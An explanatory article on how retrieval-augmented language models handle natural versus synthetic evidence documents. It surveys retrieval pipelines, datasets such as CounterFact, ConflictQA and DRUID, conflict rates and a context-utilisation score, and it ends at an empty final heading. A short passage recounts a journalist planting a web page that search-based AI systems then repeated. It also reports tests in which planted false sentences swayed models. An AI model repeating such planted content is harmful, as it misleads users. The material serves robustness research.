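# How retrieval-augmented language models handle natural and synthetic documents

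## What a retrieval-augmented model does, and what makes a document natural or synthetic

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a search step adds documents to a language model's prompt and the model uses them to answer a question. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The retriever is the component that selects the documents, and the generator is the language model that reads them and writes the answer. AI search engines and many of the assistants that companies run over their own files work this way. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis and colleagues connected a language model to a searchable store of text and showed that replacing the store could update the system's knowledge.

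Search steps fail in many ways, and researchers want to know what the generator does when the search fails. They often write, edit or plant the test documents themselves to control what each one says. A deployed system reads whatever its search returns, so a model's success or failure on the test documents may not predict how it will do in use.

### From question to answer

Anthropic illustrates retrieval with the question of how fast revenue grew at an invented company, ACME Corp, in the second quarter of 2023. The simplest systems pass the user's words straight to the retriever, while others have a model write the search queries. Google calls this step "query fan-out" in its AI search features, where the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For ACME, one query might look for the quarterly report and another for press coverage of the results.

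The retriever searches a corpus for texts that match each query. The corpus may be a firm's own filings, a copy of Wikipedia or an index of the web. Keyword search, usually with a formula known as BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense search converts the query and the texts into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and ranks the texts by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so it can match "sales rose" to a question about revenue growth. Many systems use both.

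Whole documents are often too long to search or read efficiently, so the system splits them into passages, or chunks. This is the first step that loses information. In Anthropic's example, a chunk of a financial filing includes the company's 3 percent revenue growth over the previous quarter, but not the company's name or which quarter it was. The retriever may miss this chunk, and even if it finds it, the generator lacks the information to identify the company or the period. To fix this, Anthropic attaches a short explanation to every chunk before indexing it.

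A search over millions of chunks has to be fast, which makes it rough. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that compares the query with each of the leading candidates and sorts them again. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a reranker to gather evidence on claims that fact-checkers had examined. They took the top 20 results from Google and the top 20 from Bing, split the pages into paragraphs, and kept the few paragraphs that a commercial reranker ranked highest. They split the text after the search because web search engines return whole pages.

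Finally, the system puts the remaining passages and the question into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages. The generator answers using both the prompt and what it learned in training, so the 3 percent in its answer need not come from the filing.

In some recent products, the generator also helps select the material. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a search tool with which Claude writes and runs code to discard irrelevant material before the rest enters the prompt. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are deliberately hard to locate online, filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3 to 61.6 percent and Sonnet 4.6's from 33.3 to 46.6 percent. The models searched the same web with and without filtering, so the gain came from changing which parts of it they had to read. A test that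 pastes a ready-made passage into the prompt skips this selection step.

### What the model can answer on its own

A language model can answer many questions without a document. The knowledge it draws from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is called its parametric memory.

This memory is patchy even for text the model was trained on. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat models, a family of small language models, by giving them questions along with passages from their own training data that contained the answers. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, the passages raised accuracy 2.4-fold on average for the smallest size and 1.9-fold for the largest. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the gains were 4.4-fold and 2.6-fold. The most advanced models seem to have difficulty recalling facts they have already stored. *Empty Shelves or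 Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and identified recall, rather than storage, as the main limit on their accuracy.

A document should therefore help a model most when the model answers poorly from memory. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found this pattern in a 250-question study of inertial confinement fusion, which produces fusion by compressing a small capsule of fuel. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 34.7 from memory, 48.5 with evidence from one research agent and 49.4 with evidence from another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 from memory and only 63.9 and 64.5 with evidence.

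When a document contradicts the generator's memory, the generator has no fixed rule for choosing between them. Sometimes it should follow the document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model whose training ended while Argentina held the football World Cup, and which needs a document to learn that Spain won in 2026. But a false document can have exactly the same form, and the model can judge it only by its text.

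Recent models strongly favour a document when it is the only context they are given, but how strongly depends on the conversation and the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence in front of each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rate fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5, and the false sentence overrode well-known facts less often than obscure ones. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift the balance between the document and the model's own knowledge by tens of percentage points.

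A document can also mislead without contradicting anything in memory. A passage may give ACME's growth for the wrong quarter, and the generator may report that figure anyway. Even irrelevant text can lower a model's scores. When *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added random documents to prompts, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash over a mixed set of tasks fell by 7.6 percent.

### Who wrote the text, and how it reached the prompt

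Researchers often call test documents "synthetic" without distinguishing how the text was produced from how it reached the prompt. A natural document is text that somebody wrote for a purpose other than the test and that nobody has edited for it. A synthetic document is text that somebody produced by editing an existing document, filling in a template or having a model generate it, whether for a test or for publication. Both definitions concern only how the text was produced, so either kind of document can come from a search engine or from a researcher who adds it to the prompt by hand.

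| Document | Who wrote the text | What put it in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Web page found by search | A person, for readers | The retriever |
| Real page placed by hand | A person, for readers | The researcher |
| Real page with one fact changed | A person, and then the researcher | Usually the researcher |
| Model-written page found by search | A language model, for a publisher | The retriever |
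| Passage written to deceive | An attacker or a tester, with or without a model | The retriever or the researcher |

Deployed retrieval-augmented models usually read web pages found by search, and these pages are messy. Hagström and colleagues used two commercial search engines and a reranker, yet about half of the passages they retrieved either took no clear stance on the claim or lacked the information to settle it.

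In one condition of *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions answered with lists of facts, researchers gave each model the Wikipedia page that the annotators had used for the question. Every model improved greatly, and the ranking changed. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite when answering from memory, but above both when it had the page. Although the text was natural, the researchers always supplied the right page, which no search engine does.

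A real page with one fact changed falls between natural and synthetic. In a 2021 experiment that Jeripity Venkata summarises, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and the models of the time still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47 percent of the time. The rest of the passage still fitted the original name, and Jeripity Venkata argues that this mismatch made the edit detectable. If so, the models kept to their original answer partly because of the editing, and they might have done so less often with a page whose author was consistently mistaken.

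A retailer might, for example, publish a buying guide written by a language model. Once a search engine indexes the guide, a RAG system can retrieve it like any other page. The text is synthetic, but nobody made it for a test or chose it by hand.

An adversarial document is one that somebody wrote or altered to make the system answer wrongly. It can reach the model through retrieval, or a researcher can paste it into the prompt. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Within 24 hours, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked. Germain wrote the text as an experiment, so it was no more natural than one written in a laboratory, but it reached the models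 through ordinary search. Pasting a false passage directly into the prompt tests whether it changes the answer, but not whether a retriever would have found it.

### Robustness to retrieval

"Robust", like "synthetic", is a loose term. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, that the term has little practical meaning until one specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes in the input. They also describe the usual distinction between natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise on their own where a system runs, and adversarial robustness, which concerns manipulations designed to mislead it.

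Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, supply those specifics for RAG. The quality of the answer should stay stable, and what varies is the presence, number and order of the retrieved documents. Write *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) for the score on question *q* when the prompt holds *k* documents in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) for the score with no documents. A robust model then meets three criteria:

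- Retrieval never makes the answer worse: *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0).
- More documents never make it worse: *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, *j*, *o*) whenever *k* is larger than *j*.
- The order of the documents has no effect: *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) is the same for every *o*.

The comparison is question by question, which matters because an average can hide answers that retrieval made wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 65 with documents. Retrieval may have corrected 15 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 25 and made 10 wrong. The model meets the no-worse-than-memory criterion on all 100 questions in the first case, but on only 90 in the second.

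The benchmark has 1,500 questions, each with documents retrieved from Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues tested 11 models on it in 2025 and found them highly, but not perfectly, robust. The robustness criteria may be harder to meet on tasks that require long answers. If long answers can earn partial credit, even a slight drop in score counts as a failure, whereas a short answer marked simply right or wrong fails only if it changes from right to wrong.

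High scores on these criteria suggest that retrieval does little harm, but they are weaker evidence that it helps. A generator that ignored every document would meet all three perfectly. So would one that got a question wrong under every condition, since its score could not fall further. An earlier definition by Yoran and colleagues requires retrieved text to help when it is relevant, as well as do no harm when it is not. A robustness score should therefore appear alongside accuracy with and without retrieval.

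Cao and colleagues used a retriever to choose the documents, so the mistakes in the prompt are ones that a real search makes. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead simulated bad retrieval by replacing retrieved chunks at random. As the noise level rose from 10 to 30 percent, the share of questions for which the search returned text from the right source fell from 0.711 to 0.561, and the average answer score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.548 to 0.442. The decline was gradual. This is a fair estimate of the effect of losing evidence, but real searches seldom fail at random. A retriever that misses ACME's second-quarter filing is likely to return its first-quarter filing or a competitor's, and either contains a growth figure that the generator could mistake for the answer.

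*ListQA* differs from real use in the opposite direction, because it always puts the right page in the prompt. Every model gained a great deal there, while GPT-5.4 gained about one point on the fusion questions, for which research agents had to find the evidence. The questions also differ, so how the documents were selected cannot explain the whole difference. But a developer who expects the *ListQA* gains from a deployed system is assuming that its retriever always finds the right page.

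## How test documents are made and how they differ from retrieved ones

To study how a model treats documents that contradict its memory, researchers need thousands of such documents, each paired with a question and a known wrong answer. Search engines do not return documents in that form, so researchers edit real passages, fill in templates or have a language model write the text. Each method lets researchers control some features of the text, but the result lacks other features that retrieved text has.

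### Swapping a name in a real passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. They used software to select the questions whose answer was a named entity (a person, date, number, organisation or location), replace every mention of that entity in the passage with another one, and record the replacement as the new correct answer. The question and the rest of the passage stayed the same.

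One of the questions is who you meet at the gates of heaven. The original passage describes Saint Peter guarding gates in the clouds and calls him the keeper of the keys to the kingdom. In the edited passage, the guard is Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, chosen by a rule that draws another answer of the same type at random from the dataset. Another rule swaps in a different type of entity, here the United Nations, to test the model on nonsense. A swap based on popularity, measured in Wikipedia page views, might put John Wayne at the gates. Swapping in an alias, such as Simon Peter, creates no contradiction and shows whether the editing alone affects the model.

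Because the rest of the passage stays the same, a change in the model's answer must come from the changed name. The method is also easy to apply, since software can use it on any question with a suitable answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls it the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge.

Swapping one name for another can leave the new name at odds with its surroundings, as Jeripity Venkata noted of the passage in which Mary Quant still keeps the keys to the kingdom. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a passage that makes London the capital of the United States and then mentions the Washington Monument. Longpre and colleagues had people check 80 to 100 passages of each kind. The checkers found the name grammatical in 84 percent of the random same-type swaps, against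 98 percent of the originals. When asked to mark the answer, they chose the expected one in 82 percent of the swaps, against 91 percent of the originals. But these checks mainly catch broken grammar and unclear answers, so a passage can pass both and still contradict itself.

The method also covers only questions that a name, date or number can answer, so it excludes questions about why something happened, which have no such answer to swap. Longpre and colleagues also skipped retrieval and gave the edited passages directly to the model.

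### Filling a template

Databases such as Wikidata store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (iPhone, developer, Apple). Replacing the object and putting the triple into a sentence template produces a false statement with no passage around it. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced CounterFact, the best-known collection of this kind, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They designed its 21,919 records to test model editing, which changes a model's weights so that the model produces a new fact, and not to test how models read documents. They therefore chose false facts to which the model assigned a low probability, and added rephrased prompts and prompts about related subjects, whose answers a good edit should not change. *EngramEdit* (2026) still uses the collection to test model editing.

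Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, turned CounterFact into a test of context by placing the false sentence in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model must supply the next word. They selected 10,000 cases in which the object is a single token, the unit of text that a model processes, and the model completes the true sentence correctly without seeing the false one. They could then compare the probabilities of "Apple" and "Google" at one position and trace both through the model's layers.

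The "document" in this test is a single sentence with no author, argument or surrounding text, and its wording matches the sentence the model must complete. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, measured how much this repetition matters. When they replaced the sentence to be completed with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in about 50 percent of cases instead of 5 percent. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the model's apparent reliance on the false sentence came from completing repeated text. GPT-2 small is a very weak model by current standards, and the wording mattered less for the larger models they tested.

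Dotsinski and colleagues also found faults in the data. The model was supposed to complete the true sentence correctly for every selected prompt, but Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023, did so for only 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small the number was 5,179. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and many included a product name that contains the answer, such as "Honda Aviator". A model can complete that sentence by copying a word from the prompt, so a correct completion is poor evidence that it remembers who makes the vehicle.

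### Having a model write the passage

A language model can expand a false triple into a full paragraph. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) did this to create Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs built on false triples. Xie and colleagues went further with ConflictQA and fitted the false passage to what the model under test had said it believed. They proceeded in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from memory and writes a passage in support of its answer.
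2. The researchers choose a counter-answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage in support of that. For questions about entities the counter-answer is another entity of the same type, and for true-or-false questions it is the opposite verdict.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. The model under test reads its own passage and answers again. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the model did not hold the original answer firmly.

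When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, ChatGPT answered Paris. It also wrote a passage that supported a counter-answer, the Mauritanian town of Néma. The passage cites the French government's official website and places the royal palace and the seat of government in Néma. Unlike the passage about Mary Quant, it contains no leftover details that point to the original answer. Xie and colleagues report that models accepted such passages far more readily than passages with a swapped name.

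The checks make the passages clear but unrepresentative of retrieved text. PopQA, the larger of the two question sets behind ConflictQA, has 14,267 questions, of which 8,027 remained for Llama 2 7B and 3,787 for Vicuna 33B after all the steps. The researchers removed questions on which the model had no stable answer and passages that supported their answer only weakly. But retrieved text often supports an answer weakly, and people use retrieval most where the model has no stable answer.

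Later work has made the procedure almost routine. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o invents a false answer and then a "background reference" to support it, and a fresh session of GPT-4o checks whether the reference leads to that answer. The pass rate was 95.5 percent for true-or-false questions and 97.9 percent for the rest. Because the same model wrote and judged the references, these rates show how often GPT-4o could get the intended answer from its own text, not whether the text resembles anything a person would publish.

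ConflictQA is only partly artificial. The counter-answer is sometimes true, because the model's own answer is sometimes wrong. ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly names Otto Preminger. Some of the evidence also comes from Wikipedia or human annotators. In one pair, Llama 2 7B answered that George Rankin was a lawyer, and a generated passage supports this with a degree from Harvard. The opposing passage is Wikipedia's biography of Rankin, an Australian soldier and politician. When models treat the two sides of ConflictQA differently, part of the reason may therefore be that some pairs set machine-written text against human-written text.

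### Collecting evidence from the web

Hagström and colleagues built DRUID (Dataset of Retrieved Unreliable, Insufficient and Difficult-to-understand contexts) to compare these constructions with what a search returns. It contains 1,329 claims in English, such as the claim that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes reveal whether the ingredients are safe. Most come from fact-checking organisations, including PolitiFact in the United States and Factly in India, while 224 come from Borderlines, a dataset about territorial disputes. The researchers balanced the claims across sources as far as they could, then across true, half-true and false verdicts, and then across dates before and after 2023. They dropped claims that mentioned a photo or video. The claims are real, but because of the balancing, their mix differs from that of claims circulating online.

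Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence. One is the summary the fact-checkers wrote for their own article. The rest come from searches in October 2024 that used the claim as the query. The researchers split the Google and Bing results into chunks of up to 200 words and deleted sentences that nearly repeated the claim, because the reranker otherwise tended to rank text highly when it contained little besides the claim. They then selected the four pages with the highest-ranked chunks, adjusting the choice so that at least two pieces of evidence were older than the claim. From each page they joined up to three of the best chunks into one piece of no more than 300 words. This produced 5,490 samples, each a claim with one piece of evidence. A larger version, DRUID+, has 48,517 samples and up to 40 pieces of evidence per claim, but no human labels.

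The wording of this evidence is natural, but the researchers deleted some sentences and arranged the rest. Deployed systems also cut pages up and join the parts, but they do not normally delete the sentences that best match the query. Some of DRUID's evidence is also unusually direct. Fact-checkers' own summaries make up 17 percent of the samples, and 41 percent come from fact-checking sites. Few of the questions people type into a search engine have an article devoted to settling them, so ordinary searches may well return less conclusive text than DRUID contains.

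Two crowd workers labelled each sample and were told to ignore anything they knew beyond the claim and the evidence. They first decided whether the evidence was relevant and then judged its stance on the claim. One example in the guidelines is the claim that the First Amendment does not protect hate speech. A passage explaining that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld offensive speech counts as refuting this claim, while a passage that only mentions some exceptions to free speech is relevant but insufficient.

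Almost all the evidence was relevant (5,399 samples). Of these samples, 1,760 refuted the claim, 909 supported it and 2,730 were insufficient to settle it. The insufficient group consists of 685 samples that leaned towards the claim, 557 that leaned against it, 410 that contained contradictory information and 1,078 that were neutral. In CounterFact and ConflictQA, every piece of evidence counts as sufficient.

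The annotators' agreement about what a passage supported, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was 0.80 for claims from Factly but only 0.53 for Borderlines and 0.50 for FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish organisation. Synthetic sets have no recorded disagreement of this kind because their makers decide the stance before the text is written.

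### How the texts differ

To compare the datasets, Hagström and colleagues rewrote each entry as a claim with evidence. A CounterFact entry became a false claim, for example that the BBC employs the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, with two pieces of evidence. One repeats the claim word for word, and the other names the true employer, Google. For a ConflictQA entry, the claim was Llama 2 7B's answer, and the evidence was one passage for it and one against it. They then used software to measure the texts.

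| Average per sample, or share of samples | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim length, in characters | 45 | 44 | 89 |
| Evidence length, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 61.7 | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| Share of the claim's words that recur in the evidence | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Share of the claim's named entities that recur in the evidence | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
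| Evidence with hedge words | 0.06% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Evidence with hedging phrases | 0.03% | 40.3% | 52.3% |
| Evidence that refers to an outside source | 0% | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 7.6 | 16.1 |

CounterFact differs clearly from the other datasets on nearly every measure, while ConflictQA is often close to DRUID. The average reading-ease scores of ConflictQA and DRUID differ by less than 3 points, which is small compared with the variation within each set (standard deviations of 12 and 17).

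DRUID's evidence shares fewer words with the claim than ConflictQA's does, although the deletion of near-repeats must account for some of the difference. The order reverses under Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. DRUID scores 0.12, ConflictQA 0.09 and CounterFact 0.89. Long evidence scores low on this measure even if it contains every word of the claim, so most of the gap between CounterFact and the other two comes from length.

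The row on named entities is a rough measure of how implicit the evidence is. When a passage refers only to "the senator" or "this claim", the reader has to work out the connection, and software that searches for the senator's name will not find it. On average, a little over half of the names in a DRUID claim reappear in the evidence. The figure for CounterFact is 0.75, which follows almost directly from its design, because the evidence copies the claim in half of the samples and usually keeps one of the claim's two names in the other half.

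Hedging separates DRUID from ConflictQA more clearly. DRUID's evidence is about 30 percent longer, which leaves more room to express doubt. The extra length could explain much of the gap in hedging phrases, but it could hardly explain why hedge words appear in more than twice as many passages. ChatGPT was instructed to make a case, whereas people writing web pages often had reasons to be careful. The software counts ConflictQA's mentions of outside sources, but some of those sources, such as the French government page that lists Néma as the capital, do not exist.

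Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* based on the tokens before it. A value of 16 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, DRUID's evidence averages 16.1. ConflictQA's is lower, as one would expect of text written mostly by another language model. CounterFact's is about ten times higher, partly because its sentences are false and partly because they are short and give the model little context for predicting the next word. CounterFact's values also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 538.

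Retrieved text is harder to predict than the synthetic text in ConflictQA but much easier to predict than the synthetic text in CounterFact, so an experimenter correcting for perplexity would have to adjust the two sets in opposite directions.

### How often the evidence contradicts the model

Hagström and colleagues argue that synthetic datasets exaggerate context-memory conflicts, which they describe as rare in retrieved data. To count conflicts, they asked each model to judge each claim without evidence. They recorded a conflict if the model answered "true" and the evidence refuted the claim, or "false" and the evidence supported it. They did not record one if the model answered "none", meaning it was uncertain, or if the evidence was insufficient.

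For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main text reports conflicts on 97.41 percent of CounterFact's supporting evidence, 71.16 percent of ConflictQA's refuting evidence and 58.09 percent of DRUID's supporting evidence. A rate of 58 percent is not rare. The three figures also cover different stances, and each is the higher of two rates. The paper's appendix gives the full results, and the last column below combines them, weighted by number of samples.

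| Dataset | Model | Conflict with supporting evidence | Conflict with refuting evidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.41% | 2.59% | 50.0% |
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B | 39.72% | 59.57% | 49.6% |
| ConflictQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.83% | 71.16% | 50.0% |
| ConflictQA | Pythia 6.9B | 25.68% | 73.88% | 49.8% |
| DRUID | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.09% | 7.10% | 24.5% |
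| DRUID | Pythia 6.9B | 35.75% | 25.28% | 28.8% |

The combined conflict rates for CounterFact and ConflictQA are close to 50 percent because both datasets pair every claim with one supporting and one refuting piece of evidence. Whenever a model answers "true" or "false", one of the two pieces conflicts with its answer, so the rates don't measure what the model remembers.

DRUID has no such pairing, and its combined rate is about half as high. That supports the weaker claim that conflicts are less common in DRUID than in the two synthetic sets. But they are still too common for a developer to treat as rare exceptions. About a quarter of the evidence with a clear stance contradicts the model, as do roughly one in eight of all relevant samples for Llama and one in seven for Pythia.

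The separate rates also depend on how each model answers without evidence. Llama answered "false" on 80 percent of the DRUID samples with a clear stance, so its answers often conflicted with supporting evidence and rarely with refuting evidence. Some of those answers must reflect knowledge, but others are probably guesses, since DRUID deliberately includes recent claims that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. A document counts as a conflict whether it contradicts a guess or a well-learned fact.

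The claims in ConflictQA, a synthetic set, are Llama 2 7B's answers, so the rate of 71.16 percent is also the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B agreed with an older model from the same family. For CounterFact, also synthetic, Hagström and colleagues used the version selected for facts that Pythia completes correctly, so nearly all the supporting evidence should have contradicted Pythia's memory. Only 39.72 percent did, because Pythia judged about 60 percent of the false claims to be true. A model may complete a sentence correctly and still fail to reject a false version of it. Pythia's conflict rate on supporting evidence is only 4 points higher for CounterFact than for DRUID.

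Other natural text produces conflicts more often. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) used unedited passages from six question-answering datasets. It counted a conflict when a model's answer from memory was wrong and the passage contradicted it. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage correctly said cholera. The share of conflicts ranged from 14 percent for Mixtral 8x7B on SearchQA to 82 percent for Llama 2 7B on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. On Natural Questions, which uses Google queries, it was 39 percent for Mixtral and 54 percent for Llama 2 7B.

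These rates are not directly comparable with DRUID's, because Kortukov and colleagues always supplied a passage with the right answer. But they show that conflicts with natural text can be frequent and that the rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. Mixtral had fewer conflicts than the smaller Llama 2 7B on all six datasets. A current model that knows more should conflict less often with accurate documents about older facts, but events after its training will still cause conflicts.

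Kortukov and colleagues' conflicts also differ from most synthetic ones in whether the model or the document is wrong. In the Mary Quant and Néma examples the document is wrong and the model is right, whereas in the Tesla example the document is right, so following it improves the answer. A count of conflicts alone does not distinguish these two situations.

### Topic, task and origin change together

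DRUID and the synthetic sets differ in more than how their documents came about, which is the main weakness of comparing them. CounterFact and much of ConflictQA concern simple facts from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, while DRUID concerns politics, health, science and disputed territory. A page about vaccine safety would probably contain more hedging than a page about a film director even if the same person wrote both. DRUID's claims are also twice as long and often contain several assertions, which makes it harder for a single passage to settle them.

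The datasets were also built for different tasks: sentence completion for CounterFact, question answering for ConflictQA, and fact-checking for DRUID. Hagström and colleagues argue that rewriting the synthetic sets as claims does no harm. In their supporting experiment, switching off certain components of Pythia had almost the same effect on the original and rewritten versions of CounterFact. This is reassuring about the model's internal mechanism on one dataset, but it does not explain why Pythia accepted 60 percent of the false claims in a set built from facts it was supposed to know.

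Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking covers a limited range of subjects and that their findings may not apply to other tasks. Their measurements are good evidence that CounterFact and ConflictQA do not resemble this body of retrieved text, but they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the text being synthetic. Measuring that would require comparing retrieved and synthetic documents that give the same information in answer to the same question. ConflictQA allows a partial comparison because it contains passages from both Wikipedia and ChatGPT on the same kinds of question, but the published averages combine the two.

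## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

CounterFact and ConflictQA differ from retrieved text in length, hedging and other ways, but these differences matter for a robustness test only if they change how a model uses the evidence. To test whether they do, Hagström and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B judge the claims in CounterFact, ConflictQA and DRUID twice, first without the evidence and then with it. They measured context utilisation, which is how far the evidence moved each answer in the direction it supported. Both models are small and old, so the results are better evidence about the datasets than about current systems.

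### A score for context utilisation

Hagström and colleagues recorded the probability of each possible answer ("True", "False" or "None"), because evidence can shift a model's judgement without changing the answer it prints. A probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, so they divided each change by the largest change possible in the same direction. For an answer *t*, a claim *C* and evidence *E*, the scaled change has two forms.

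If the probability rises or stays the same:

Δ*P*(*t*) = (*P*(*t* | *C*, *E*) − *P*(*t* | *C*)) / (1 − *P*(*t* | *C*))

If the probability falls:

Δ*P*(*t*) = (*P*(*t* | *C*, *E*) − *P*(*t* | *C*)) / *P*(*t* | *C*)

A value of 1 means that the evidence made the model certain of the answer, and −1 means that it reduced the answer's probability to zero. The accumulated context usage, or ACU, combines the values for the three answers:

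ACU = (1/3) Σ *D*(*t*) Δ*P*(*t*)

For evidence with a clear stance, *D*(*t*) is 1 for the answer the evidence supports and −1 for the other two. The score therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

Suppose that a passage refutes a claim, and that the model's probabilities change as follows.

| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Scaled change | *D* | Contribution |
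|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, so the ACU is about 0.31. That is less than a third of the maximum even though the model changed its answer from "True" to "False", so a modest average can include many complete reversals.

### Synthetic and retrieved evidence compared

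The scores that Hagström and colleagues print for each kind of evidence leave out the division by three. The table below restores it.

| Dataset | Model | ACU, supporting evidence | ACU, refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| ConflictQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| ConflictQA | Pythia 6.9B | 0.58 | −0.22 |
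| DRUID | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| DRUID | Pythia 6.9B | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data exaggerate two behaviours: strong use of supporting evidence, and movement away from refuting evidence, which they call "context-repulsion". Both behaviours are clear on ConflictQA. On DRUID, both models used supporting evidence much less than on ConflictQA, and neither moved away from refuting evidence on average. The CounterFact results fit the conclusion less well, because Llama moved towards the refuting evidence and Pythia used supporting evidence about four times as much on DRUID as on CounterFact.

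Models can get similar scores by behaving differently. After reading a ConflictQA passage, Pythia judged 99 percent of the claims true when the passage supported them and 97 percent when the passage refuted them. Its high score for support and its negative score for refutation both came from answering "True" to almost everything. DRUID has similar cases. For example, Pythia's probability for the toothpaste claim rose from 0.42 to 0.60 after it read a passage explaining that no such colour code exists.

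Llama mostly became uncertain when it read refuting evidence. Without evidence it accepted 5,709 of ConflictQA's 8,023 claims. After reading the evidence it accepted only 2,826, but it answered "None" to 4,149 and "False" to fewer claims than before. For the CounterFact claim that Airbus produces the Honda SFX, Llama's probability for "False" fell from 0.64 to 0.37 when the evidence named Honda as the producer, while "None" rose from 0.16 to 0.42. Answering "None" lowers the ACU, but it is a much milder failure than answering that the claim is true.

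Llama's scores also depended on whether the evidence agreed with its memory. In both ConflictQA and DRUID, it scored low on the evidence that mostly contradicted its memory (refuting evidence in ConflictQA, supporting evidence in DRUID) and high on the rest. The contrast between the datasets could therefore come from the choice of claims, even if Llama read both kinds of text equally well. CounterFact is an exception, since nearly all its supporting evidence contradicted Llama's memory and Llama still used it. But that evidence repeats the claim word for word, which makes its stance easy to recognize.

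The comparison also depends on the prompts, which Hagström and colleagues tuned on 390 DRUID samples to maximize use of the evidence. With the tuned prompts, Llama's average ACU over all evidence was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt that had no worked examples, it was 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on both synthetic sets, so changing the prompt moved DRUID from the highest score to the lowest. A result from ConflictQA need not hold for retrieved evidence, but these scores do not isolate the effect of a document's origin.

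### Which properties of the text predict its influence

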